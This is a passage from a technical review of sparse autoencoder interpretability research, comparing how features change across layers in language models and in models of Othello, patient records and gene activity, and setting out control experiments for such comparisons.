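Steering towards refusal became harder with depth in all three models, while deleting single-word features did more damage at greater depth in Gemma. These results are compatible because a change in a late layer can easily raise or lower one token's score, but a refusal takes many words and may depend on a decision computed in earlier layers.

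Steering coefficients aren't directly comparable between layers because the length of the residual stream's vectors changes. Khan and colleagues excluded their result at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B because the steered text became incoherent, which they attribute to this change in length. Their refusal detector, which searches for fixed phrases, also missed 42.5% of refusals in a check.

*The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) tested layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 of Gemma 2 2B and found that steering for general preferences about how a model should answer worked best at layer 12, close to the middle. This may be because later layers can correct an imprecise change. In *MoRFI* (2026), the most effective changes at a middle layer pushed features well past the values the researchers were trying to restore, but still improved the model's answers. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in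 Large Language Models* (2026) found that changes in the middle layers of Pythia 2.8B largely preserved the ranking of possible next tokens, while some changes in late layers disrupted it.

A change at one layer carries through to later layers, so the best layer for steering may not be the one that uses the concept. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model at layer 16 and measured how close its SAE activations came to those of a target dataset at layers 16, 20, 24, 28 and 31. The steering coefficient that brought them closest was similar at all five layers. Any of the later layers could therefore have produced the effect on the output.

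A fairer comparison of depths would adjust the steering at each layer until it changed the output probabilities by the same total amount, then measure how much of that change was toward the intended concept. Kaneko and colleagues compared steering methods this way for sentiment and truthfulness, but they steered all the layers at once, so their results can't be used to rank layers.

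## Evidence from models of games, patients and cells

Researchers have no agreed list of the features that a given layer of a language model should contain, so when an SAE doesn't find a feature, they can't easily tell whether the model lacks it or the SAE missed it. Models trained on board games, patient records or gene activity allow firmer tests, because a program can replay a game and work out where every piece stands, and doctors and biologists had already sorted drugs and genes into groups.

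In these models, features of the current input tend to appear in earlier layers than features that take more computation. But in a model of the board game Othello, SAEs trained on later layers have fewer features that match simple facts about the board, even though the board can be read more accurately from the full activation vectors in those layers. Fewer recognisable features therefore don't mean that the model represents less.

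### Board positions as an answer key

In Othello, two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained to predict legal moves from the moves so far. The most widely used version has eight layers and was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves.

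The model never sees the board, so it must infer the colour of each disc from the moves. Empty squares are easy to identify because, apart from the four central squares, which start with discs, a square is empty until someone plays there. Corner discs are also easy because they never change colour. A disc near the centre can change colour many times, so its colour depends on much of the game.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used such facts to score SAEs for Othello and chess. To measure coverage, they found the single feature that best detects each fact, such as "there is a knight on f3", and averaged these features' F1 scores. To measure board reconstruction, they labeled each feature with every fact that holds at least 95% of the time when the feature fires, combined the labels of all active features,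 and compared the result with the real board.

Both scores count only facts on the researchers' list, which has 768 piece positions for chess and 128 for Othello. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game, but all at one layer, so their results can't show how features change with depth.

### From moves to legal moves

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, trained SAEs on the residual stream after every layer of OthelloGPT. They looked for features that indicated whether a square was empty or whose disc was on it, then counted how often each square appeared among the best features from ten random seeds. After layer 0, which they call layer 1, corner and edge squares appeared most often. After layers 1 and 3, central squares were also common.

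They conclude that early layers capture static facts such as the board's edges, and that deeper layers may capture discs that change colour, because discs near the centre flip often. They inferred the second part only from which squares appeared, and didn't test whether any feature responds when a disc changes colour. Corners may appear early just because their colours are the easiest to work out.

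They also looked for features that detect stable discs, which can't change colour for the rest of the game. In one run, about 46 feature-square pairs passed their test in each of layers 1 to 3, compared with 6 in each of the last two layers. With another seed, the difference was smaller, with about 36 pairs compared with 15.

Labels can be wrong even in a game. Du and colleagues counted any edge disc next to a stable disc as stable. If the two discs have different colours, the opponent may still be able to trap the edge disc against the stable one. The features may therefore detect filled edges and corners rather than stable discs, a possibility the team also raises.

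The team's comparison with linear probes is hard to interpret. The probes became more accurate with depth, while the SAE maps showed clearer patterns of edges and central squares. But the two methods examined different parts of the model, which could explain the difference. The SAE maps use features of the residual stream, and the probe maps count MLP neurons whose weights point in a similar direction to a probe.

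*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) gives more direct evidence of what each layer adds, because its dictionaries read the separate outputs of the attention and MLP parts:

| Where the features appear | What they respond to |
|---|---|
| Layer 0, attention and MLP | The square of the current move, sometimes with the direction of the discs it flips |
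| Layers 1 to 4 | Whether a particular square holds the player's own disc or the opponent's |
| Layer 5, attention | Whether a square is empty |
| Layer 5, MLP | Whether a move is legal |

The legal-move features directly raise the score of their move. This order resembles Llama's, where early features recognise the current token and late ones promote the next. Empty squares are easy to identify but appear in the output of layer 5, so the order doesn't simply run from easy facts to hard ones. This information may appear there because a legal move needs an empty square. The list contains only examples, so it doesn't show how many features of each kind a layer has.

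### Board features that SAEs miss

Du and colleagues cite an early experiment in which an SAE applied to a late layer found only 9 of 180 board features that linear probes could detect. All nine showed whether a square was empty. In a follow-up on the same model, earlier layers and a less restrictive SAE design raised the total to 33, and layers 2 and 3 gave the best results.

Linear probes can still read the board from the residual stream in late layers, where the count is low. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that probes identified the state of a square with about 99.4% accuracy at layers 5, 6 and 7 of OthelloGPT. They also compared eight types of SAE at layer 5, all with 8,192 features and between 184 and 260 active at once. The F1 score for board reconstruction ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. Differences in the model or layer can't explain this range, because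 both were the same for every SAE. The type of SAE may not explain all of it, because the SAEs came from two teams with somewhat different training methods.

Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, compared all six layers of a smaller model that plays on a 6 × 6 board. For each SAE feature, Zhang trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, to predict when the feature fires. The questions came from about 700 facts about the board and the moves so far. A layer 0 feature, for example, fired until someone played on square 8. The share of features that the trees could predict depends on the cutoff:

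| Layer | Average number of active features | F1 above 0.99 | F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 36% | 50% |
| 1 | 45 | 28% | 61% |
| 2 | 37 | 21% | 64% |
| 3 | 24 | 15% | 64% |
| 4 | 23 | 10% | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 7% | 43% |

With the stricter cutoff, the share falls at every layer, which Zhang interprets as a shift from simple facts to complex representations. With the looser cutoff, the share rises until the middle of the model and then falls. Linear probes read the board with 79% accuracy at layer 0, 98% at layer 4 and 97% at layer 5, so the board becomes easier to read even as features that follow a simple rule almost perfectly become rarer.

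One explanation is that later features represent combinations of squares. Whether a move is legal depends on whole lines of discs, so a layer that computes legal moves may not need a separate feature for each square. The facts Zhang chose would then describe the later features less well, even if each feature had a clear meaning in the game.

The result for layer 5 has another problem. Its SAE has 256 active features on an average token, but the activation vector has only 128 numbers, so the SAE no longer gives a sparse description. Zhang argues that the features that are hard to explain must reflect the model, because the SAEs barely change the accuracy of its moves. But Zhang trained the SAEs to preserve the model's predictions, and many different dictionaries could do that. Some of them might have features that are easier to explain.

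Interventions show that the effect of removing board features also depends on the layer. Zhang removed nine features for an opponent's disc on one square from the layer 4 transcoder, which replaced that layer's MLP. The probability of a move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.37%. Similar interventions at layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect, perhaps because other features carried the same information or later layers restored it. These tests used a single game, so they show that the model can depend on such features at layer 4, but not how often it does.

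### Why hard to reconstruct doesn't mean abstract

Medical records provide less exact answers than a game board, but they have standard codes and known outcomes. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* covers FlatASCEND, an eight-layer transformer that predicts the next event in a patient's record. Each token is an event such as a drug, a diagnosis or a test result in a certain range. The researchers trained TopK SAEs at ten points, from the input (point 0) to the final output (point 9), with at most 16 of 3,072 features active at once.

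The paper reports that explained variance follows a U-shaped curve in two datasets, but its full results show a decline from the input in both and a recovery near the output in only one. In INSPECT, a set of outpatient records, explained variance fell from almost 100% at the input to 84.8% at point 6, then recovered slightly to 86.0%. In MIMIC-IV, a set of intensive-care records, it was 89.5% at point 6 and kept falling to 88.4% at the end.

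The researchers take the low point as a sign of distributed representations far from individual tokens. However, a vector is also harder to reconstruct when it contains more features. Suppose a vector is the sum of 20 perpendicular features of equal strength, and the SAE has one entry for each. With only 16 active entries, the SAE can capture at most 80% of the vector's squared length, even if all 20 features are as simple as "this patient had a sodium test". A vector with one strong feature for "this patient is recovering" would be more abstract but easier to reconstruct.

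The near-perfect result at the input fits this explanation. The stream there holds little besides the current event, and the INSPECT vocabulary has only 220 event types, far fewer than the number of SAE features. At point 6, raising the number of active features from 8 to 16 and then 32 increased explained variance from 67% to 85% and then 94%, whereas halving or doubling the dictionary size changed it by less than one percentage point.

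Other results are more directly relevant to abstraction. In INSPECT, the average feature fired on 2.9 types of event at the input and 29.9 at point 6. In MIMIC-IV, one feature at point 6 fired on three classes of drug that doctors use together to sedate patients on ventilators. But a feature can fire on many types of event without being abstract. For example, a feature for one drug might stay active through every event that follows it. The researchers compared only two points this way, so they haven't shown a steady increase through the layers.

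Predicting patient outcomes tests SAE features without relying on their labels. The researchers used the first 48 hours of intensive-care records in MIMIC-IV to predict which patients would die in hospital. At point 6, predictions from the full activation vectors had an AUC of 0.914, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions from the SAE features had an AUC of 0.836, lower than the 0.864 from counting the events in the record. As in Othello, the layer contained useful information that was harder to use from the SAE features.

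### Features in models of cells

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* covers two models of gene activity, Geneformer, which has 18 layers, and scGPT, which has 12. Geneformer reads a cell as a list of genes ordered by how active they are, so its tokens are genes. To label a feature, the study takes the 20 genes that activate it most strongly and tests whether they overlap with known gene groups in five biological databases more than chance would predict.

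The match rate of 2–3% between adjacent layers applies only to Geneformer. A feature counts as matched if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with that of any feature in the other layer. The detailed figures cover only the 4,608 features of layer 0, of which 114 had a match at layer 1, 67 at layer 4, 10 at layer 8 and none from layer 12 onwards.

Features that persisted across more layers were also less likely to match a known group of genes. Among layer 0 features, 59.6% of those found in at most three layers had a match, compared with 3.7% of those found in four to ten layers. But the second group contains only about 80 features, about three of which had a match. The persistent features may represent broad properties, such as a gene's place in the ordered list, which a test for groups of related genes would miss.

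The study concludes that Geneformer rebuilds its biological content at every layer. The matching test can't establish this because it compares directions, and a feature's direction can change while its meaning stays the same, as happened in the crosscoders and during the training of Pythia. The study also compared activations at three pairs of layers, five or six layers apart, and linked at least 97% of the earlier features to a later one. This test is much looser, since a feature passes if just one of thousands of later features fires with it at least eight times as often as chance predicts. The share of content that persists is probably between the two results.

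Part of the turnover may also come from the SAEs. In the clinical model, three SAEs trained on the same data at point 6 with different random seeds shared only 21% of their features at the same cosine threshold, compared with 42% at the input. The much lower rate in Geneformer suggests that many directions do change between its layers. To measure how many, researchers would need to train at least two SAEs on the same Geneformer layer and compare them in the same way.

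The match rate also isn't directly comparable with the higher rates for GPT-2 small, because one of those studies used a cosine threshold of 0.3 and the other used correlations between activations. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 would lower the first study's rate, but neither study shows by how much.

Laboratory experiments test whether the gene features capture more than which genes are active together. The study used data from cells in which scientists had suppressed one gene at a time. For 48 genes that control other genes, it checked whether the features that changed matched the known targets. With SAEs trained on several tissues, they matched for none of the 48 genes at layer 0, four at layer 5, five at layer 11 and one at layer 17. The peak in the middle layers rests on very few cases, but the low totals show that features can match known groups of genes without capturing which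 gene controls which.

### What carries over to language models

The Othello evidence that an SAE can miss information in its layer is the result that transfers best to language models. They have the same basic architecture as the Othello models and are studied with the same kinds of SAE, so if French features became rarer after layer 20, that alone wouldn't show the model had stopped representing French.

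The order of features in Othello carries over less completely. A model can't work out the colour of a flipped disc until it has combined several moves, and it can't choose a legal move until it has some information about the board. Language has similar dependencies. In Pythia-70M, for example, information about whether a noun is singular or plural has to reach the verb's position before it can affect the verb. But a language model handles many such tasks at once, and each may start and finish at a different layer, so the layer numbers from Othello don't show where the same stages would occur in Gemma or Llama.

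The proportions of features don't carry over to language models either. OthelloGPT has about 60 possible moves and the clinical model has a few hundred types of event, whereas a language model has tens of thousands of tokens or more and must also store facts about the world. Random Othello games don't require strategy. A language model may need many more features for particular words and topics, so the share of its features that describe an underlying state, like the board, could be much smaller.

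## Whether layer differences come from the model or the autoencoder

In Othello, researchers can check an SAE against the board. For a language model, they need control experiments instead, such as repeating the analysis on a network with random weights or training two SAEs on the same layer. The common claim that features respond to a wider range of tokens in later layers holds up under these controls, since the pattern appears in trained models but not in random networks. Average label scores are weaker evidence, because they are often similar for trained and random networks. Claims that features appear or vanish between layers are harder to judge, because few studies have measured how much two SAEs trained on the same layer differ.

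### Transformers with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of each model in which they had replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a negative control, they ran the trained model but gave each token a new random starting vector every time it appeared, so features had no stable words to respond to.

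A language model wrote descriptions of 100 features from each SAE. It then read passages with certain tokens marked and used each description to judge whether the feature fired on those tokens. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the negative control scored close to chance. The gap in scores was wider in the smallest models. Explained variance was broadly similar for trained and random networks.

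A random network can produce features that are easy to label because it preserves much of the structure of its input. Suppose a starting vector is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where z holds a few non-zero strengths. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The new vector has just as sparse a description, because the directions change from the columns of D to those of WD but the strengths in z stay the same. At layer 20 of one random network, a feature fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". A labelling model can easily describe a feature that fires on one token, even though the network has learned nothing.

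To separate the two kinds of network, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. They added up the feature's activation on each token in its strongest examples and calculated the entropy of the resulting distribution. A feature that fires only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, while one that divides its activation equally among four tokens has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. This measure changed with depth only in the trained models:

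| Measure | Trained models | Random copies |
|---|---|---|
| Label scores in the 70M, 160M and 410M models | Fall with depth | Fall with depth |
| Label scores in the 1B model | No overall fall | No overall fall |
| Spread over tokens | Rises with depth | Usually lower, with no similar rise |
| Features in the 6.9B model that are both widely spread and well described | Present | Absent |

A fall in label scores through the layers is therefore not evidence of learned processing, at least in small Pythia models. The rise in the entropy of the tokens on which a feature fires is better evidence that later features depend less on single tokens. High entropy alone doesn't show abstraction, because it also occurred in the negative control, where the labels meant nothing. But only the trained model had features that fired on many tokens and still fitted their descriptions. Many late features can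 still promote particular tokens, as Liu and Deng found, because the entropy covers only the tokens on which a feature fires.

These results give more reason to doubt the scores than to doubt SAEs. Heap and colleagues point out that Karvonen and colleagues found far more structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

### Autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE. They froze either the decoder directions or the encoder rows at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, the decoder directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

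These SAEs were scored on several tests. The probing test finds the single feature that best separates texts by a property such as language or sentiment, then measures that feature's accuracy. The editing test tries to change one fact about a token without changing others. For example, it copies feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan while still treating French as its language. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

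The following results are for BatchTopK SAEs on two layers of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active features per token:

| SAE | Explained variance, layer 12 | Explained variance, layer 19 | Probing, layer 12 | Probing, layer 19 | Editing, layer 12 | Editing, layer 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 89% | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 79% | 81% | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
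| Frozen random decoder | 57% | 56% | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Frozen random encoder | 48% | 56% | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

Probing improves from layer 12 to layer 19 in every row. The gain therefore doesn't depend on a fully learned dictionary, and probably reflects information that is easier to read from the later activations. Editing gets worse in every row and ends near 0.5. An edit that changed nothing would also score 0.5, because it would get 0 for changing the intended fact and 1 for leaving the others alone. So the low score at layer 19 doesn't show that the SAE's features are worse there. The edit may come after attention has already carried the information about the city to other tokens.

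Explained variance was the only one of these scores on which the fully trained SAEs were consistently better than the rest. Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons across the two Gemma layers and one layer of Llama 3 8B. The fully trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Label scores were close, at 0.90 for a fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the version that stayed near its random start.

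That version is less random than it sounds, though. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6v

where v is perpendicular to r and free to point wherever training moves it. Each direction can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with something it has learned, which is a strong alignment in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The frozen SAEs also learned something, because training still adjusted either the encoder or the decoder. The results show that the scores are poor at detecting a badly limited dictionary, but not that ordinary SAEs learn nothing.

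Even explained variance can't show that an SAE has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. SAEs trained on two layers could therefore explain the same share of variance even if one had recovered far more of its layer's features than the other.

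### Two autoencoders on the same layer

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. They matched the features one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

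Two SAEs trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, each with about 32,000 features, shared 42% of them. Two trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia MLP, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had good labels, including one that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865, but the closest feature in another SAE responded to something unrelated.

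The overlap also depended on the layer. It was nearly constant through the middle layers but lower in the early layers and the last one. Researchers who train one SAE per layer and match neighbouring dictionaries could therefore see more turnover at both ends of the model even if its features changed at a constant rate.

A comparison between layers needs the overlap within a layer as its baseline. Suppose an SAE finds each feature of a layer with probability p, regardless of what other SAEs find. Two SAEs on that layer will then share a proportion p of their features. If a proportion q of an earlier layer's features carry over to it, the match rate between the two layers will be pq. This gives

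q = match rate between the layers / match rate within the later layer

If the match rate is 42% within the later layer and a hypothetical 30% between layers, then q, the share of features that persist, is about 71%. Without the within-layer baseline, we would conclude from the same numbers that 70% of the features had vanished. The estimate is rough because SAEs find common features more reliably than rare ones. If common features are also more likely to persist, q will be too high.

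The overlap between SAEs trained from different random seeds also depends on their settings. Paulo and Belrose found that it fell with wider dictionaries or more active features and rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small use L1, so random seeds may explain less of the turnover between layers that Balcells and colleagues found in that model than one would estimate from the figures for Pythia and Llama.

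Using the same seed at every layer creates the opposite problem. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind started every SAE in Gemma Scope from one seed, which may have inflated the matches that Balagansky and colleagues found between layers. In one SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained, most decoder directions still had a cosine near 0.8 with their random start after a tenth of the training. If two SAEs begin with the same direction and each stays that close to it, their directions will have a cosine of about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even if they have learned unrelated things. That is above the 0.5 cutoff that Laptev and colleagues used to trace features through Gemma. The size of the effect is unknown because we don't know how close the finished Gemma Scope directions are to their starting points.

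Unshared features may be less important to the model than one would expect from their number. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs across seeds, models, layers and dictionary sizes. Stable features accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve predictions. Unstable features each had little effect, and most responded to rare surface forms. A survey that counts every feature equally could therefore overstate how much of a layer concerns particular words.

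Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features from different seeds lie in the same low-dimensional subspaces. For example, one SAE might use two perpendicular directions in a plane, and another might use the same pair rotated by 50 degrees. The cosine between a direction from the first SAE and one from the second would be at most 0.77, yet both pairs span the whole plane. Matching single features between layers could therefore miss agreement that comparing subspaces would detect.

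### Whether matched features have the same effect

Two features can point in nearly the same direction and still fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what happens when a researcher deletes each one. The main tests used DINOv2, a vision model with 12 layers, which Li numbers from 1. If δ is the change in the model's output from deleting a feature, and δ′ is the change from deleting its match in an SAE with another seed, then

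output error = sum of ‖δ′ − δ‖² / sum of ‖δ‖²

with both sums taken over a set of images. A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25.

| Layer of DINOv2 | Features per SAE | Matched pairs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

No pair passed when Li matched features to an SAE with random decoder directions or shuffled the matches among trained features. The pairs that did pass are therefore very unlikely to have passed by chance.

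Agreement rises by 29 percentage points from layer 6 to layer 11 at equal width, but halving the dictionary's width at layer 11 raises it by just as much. The layer 6 SAEs also averaged 552 active features per token, compared with 76 for the narrower SAEs at layer 11. Depth is therefore only one possible cause of the rise, and measurements at two layers can't show whether agreement keeps rising all the way to the output.

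The extra layers between layer 6 and the output are an unlikely explanation, because a test at the edited layer itself gave almost the same answers. It uses three quantities: the cosine of the two decoder directions (c), the cosine of the two features' activations across tokens (ρ) and the ratio of their overall strengths (r):

error at the layer = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

If two features have equal strengths, a direction cosine of 0.95 and an activation cosine of 0.9, the error is 2 − 1.71 = 0.29, so the pair fails even though the directions are close. With the same cutoff of 0.25, this test disagreed with the output test on only 34 of 2,560 pairs at layer 6. So most of the disagreement between seeds is already present in what the features add at that layer.

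### The effect of more training data

Some of the disagreement between SAEs comes from training on too few tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. For a BatchTopK SAE at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference after far fewer tokens, so good reconstruction doesn't mean that the individual features have settled.

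Stecher and colleagues' SAEs, which were trained far less than this, might therefore learn different features even from a single checkpoint. The number of persistent features was similar across seeds, but the features themselves may have differed.

### The case for stable features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* offers a more favourable explanation of the disagreements, in which SAEs could differ considerably even though the underlying features are real. The theory assumes that a model builds each vector from a few members of a fixed set of features, called atoms. A small SAE should recover the most common atoms, and larger SAEs should keep those and add rarer ones.

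The researchers compared SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, at a cosine similarity cutoff of 0.7. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the main axes of variation, the overlap was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

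These results are compatible with those of Paulo and Belrose. A wider dictionary has more room for rare features, which are the hardest to recover consistently. Overlap should therefore fall with width, while the common features remain stable. The evidence weakens the view that SAE features are mostly arbitrary, but the tests didn't cover the layers of a language model, and the researchers name residual streams as a next step.

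The theory also has a consequence for comparing layers. It guarantees that an SAE with room for m features will recover an atom if

frequency of the atom ≥ C × combined frequency of all atoms after the m most common

where C is a constant. Suppose a French feature is equally common at layers 5 and 20, but layer 20 has many more rare features. The right-hand side is then larger at layer 20, and the French feature may no longer meet the condition. SAEs of equal width could find it at layer 5 and miss it at layer 20, although the model represents it equally often at both. Equal widths are therefore necessary for a fair comparison but may not be enough.

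### How splitting and absorption distort a profile

Splitting and absorption can leave a general feature out of an SAE's dictionary even though the model still represents it. A combined feature for "animal" and "dog" lets the SAE describe a dog with one active feature instead of two. An SAE with a small dictionary, or a strict limit on active features, may therefore learn only such combinations and have no feature that fires on animals in general.

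*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* traces this in one of the embedding models with a feature for words that begin with "a". The table gives the share of words with each opening on which the broad "a" feature fired:

| Features in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

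At the middle width, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" had mostly replaced the broad feature. At the largest width, the SAE had both the broad feature and the narrow ones. The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many active features as the largest, so the main cause was probably too low an L0 rather than too narrow a dictionary.

The same thing could happen between layers whose SAEs differ in L0. In Bloom's set, L0 rises with depth, so training pushes the early SAEs more strongly to merge general features into specific ones. This would make early layers look more tied to particular words and later layers more abstract. That is the most widely reported pattern, so a survey using those SAEs would need to check for it at other levels of L0. More training data is unlikely to solve the problem, because Ghosh and colleagues found that it didn't consistently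 reduce absorption.

### Outliers, dead features and activation size

The number of usable features can also vary between layers for reasons unrelated to what the layers represent. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same settings to train SAEs on layers throughout ESM3, a protein model. More than 80% of features were dead in early layers, but fewer than 20% were dead in later ones.

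The cause is a few dimensions whose values are large and nearly the same for every token. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000, while the others vary by about 1. An encoder row with a weight of +0.01 on the large dimension gets a constant contribution of +10, so the feature fires on everything. With a weight of −0.01 it gets −10, and the feature never fires. In general, the encoder's output before the sparsity rule is

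w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

where w is the encoder row and μ is the average activation vector. The first term is the same for every token, and only the second depends on the input. If the first is very negative, no input can activate the feature.

Simon and colleagues measure the problem with γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. They derive the share of features that start out permanently negative:

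share dead at the start = Φ(−C/γ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and C is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 tokens. The share of dead features is close to zero when γ is 1, about 20% when it is 5, and about 39% when it is 15. TopK SAEs have more dead features, because a feature's value must also be among the largest for it to become active. With 64 active features out of 8,192, a similar formula gives about 94% dead at the start when γ is 5. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89 with the shares of features that died in these two ways.

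Training revives some of these features, but slowly when γ is high. Subtracting the average vector before training works much better. At layer 24 of ESM3, it cut dead features from about 75% to nearly zero, and the SAE captured 127 of 187 known biological concepts instead of 73, with 8,192 features in both cases. Without that step, differences between layers in the number of concepts captured would partly reflect differences in γ.

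Language models are less affected. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead features on every language model they tried, though mostly at one middle layer of each. They also describe a second cause of dead features that centring doesn't fix, which is activations that vary in very few directions. Centring tends to leave many features dead when the effective number of dimensions is below about 2% of the total. At the last layer of Pythia-160M, where Stecher and colleagues found only 37 active features, the effective number was 13 out of 768, or 1.7%. If the two studies' measures are comparable, this may explain why so few features were active there. Rescaling the activations to vary equally in all directions removed the remaining dead features in the cases Simon and colleagues tested.

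Layers can also appear to differ simply because activations are larger in some than in others. In the examples that Heap and colleagues give from a fully randomised Pythia-6.9B, a feature for "Pul" reached a strength of 3.4 at layer 0, one for "Christian" reached 22 at layer 4, and one for "Stark" reached 80 at layer 20. These are only three features, but a fixed cutoff of 5, like the one in Mahran and Simbeck's survey of novels, would exclude the first and include the other two. A count of strong features could therefore rise with depth even in a network with random weights.

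### Controls for a comparison between layers

A sound comparison of layers would include the following:

1. At least two SAEs per layer with different random seeds, so that researchers can compare the match rate between layers with the rate within each layer. The seeds should also differ between layers.
2. Equal dictionary widths, rather than widths that grow with depth, and equal amounts of training data, with centred and rescaled activations and a similar share of live features at every layer.
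3. Several levels of L0 at each layer. With equal L0, the SAE may reconstruct some layers worse than others, while equal explained variance may require different numbers of active features. A reliable profile should keep its shape under both conditions.
4. A copy of the model with random weights, with new SAEs and labels for each layer. Only the part of the profile that differs from this copy is evidence of learning.
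5. An SAE with a frozen random decoder at each layer, for any score that supposedly measures the quality of learned features.
6. A second SAE family, since families can disagree about the effect of deleting a feature for the same word.

Most of the surveys and matching studies used public SAEs and couldn't apply the first control. The full set of controls takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 2 2B, two seeds and three levels of L0 at all 26 layers would require 156 SAEs, and a random copy of the model would double that to 312. At the 12 hours per SAE that Korznikov and colleagues needed on one A100 processor, training them would take 3,744 hours, or about five months on a single processor, before adding the frozen decoders or a second family. Applying every control to only four or five layers would take far less time. For Gemma 3, researchers could start with the repeated runs that McDougall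 and colleagues have already released.

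## Comparison with evidence from other methods

Researchers have also compared layers using linear probes, lenses, layer deletion, single neurons and brain recordings. The results broadly support the order that SAE surveys suggest: the first layers deal mostly with the current token, the middle layers with context and the last layers with the next token. They fit less well with the SAE studies in which many features appear or vanish at every layer. In a November 2026 study, the outputs of single neurons kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so some of that turnover may come from how SAEs group a model's activity.

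### Probes and lenses

A linear probe is a classifier for one property that researchers choose in advance. They collect activation vectors from texts with and without the property, then train a weight vector w and an offset b so that

score = w · x + b

is positive when the property is present. One probe per layer gives a layer profile. A probe can't miss a property because a dictionary lacks an entry for it, as SAEs did with board positions in Othello. But it finds only what researchers look for, and it shows only that the information is readable, which is the weakest meaning of "specialises".

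*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) limited each probe to a few neurons to see how concentrated the information was. It covered more than 100 properties in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers represented many features through combinations of neurons, while some higher-level features of the context seemed to have their own neurons in the middle layers. This fits the usual order of features across layers, and it suggests that layers also differ in how they store features.

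A concept may matter most at a different layer from the one where a probe works best. Henry (2026), in *Causally Active, Not Decorative*, tested 17 concepts in 26 models by removing each concept's direction from the residual stream. In 304 of the 442 concept-model pairs, removing the direction slightly after the region where the concept was easiest to read suppressed the concept more than removing it at the peak of that region. For negation in GPT-2 XL, 59% of the separation between negated and other texts survived removal at the peak, compared with 31% at the later point. However, the model has fewer layers left to rebuild a concept after a later removal, which could explain part of the difference. In Gemma models, later removal suppressed the concept more in only 44% of cases.

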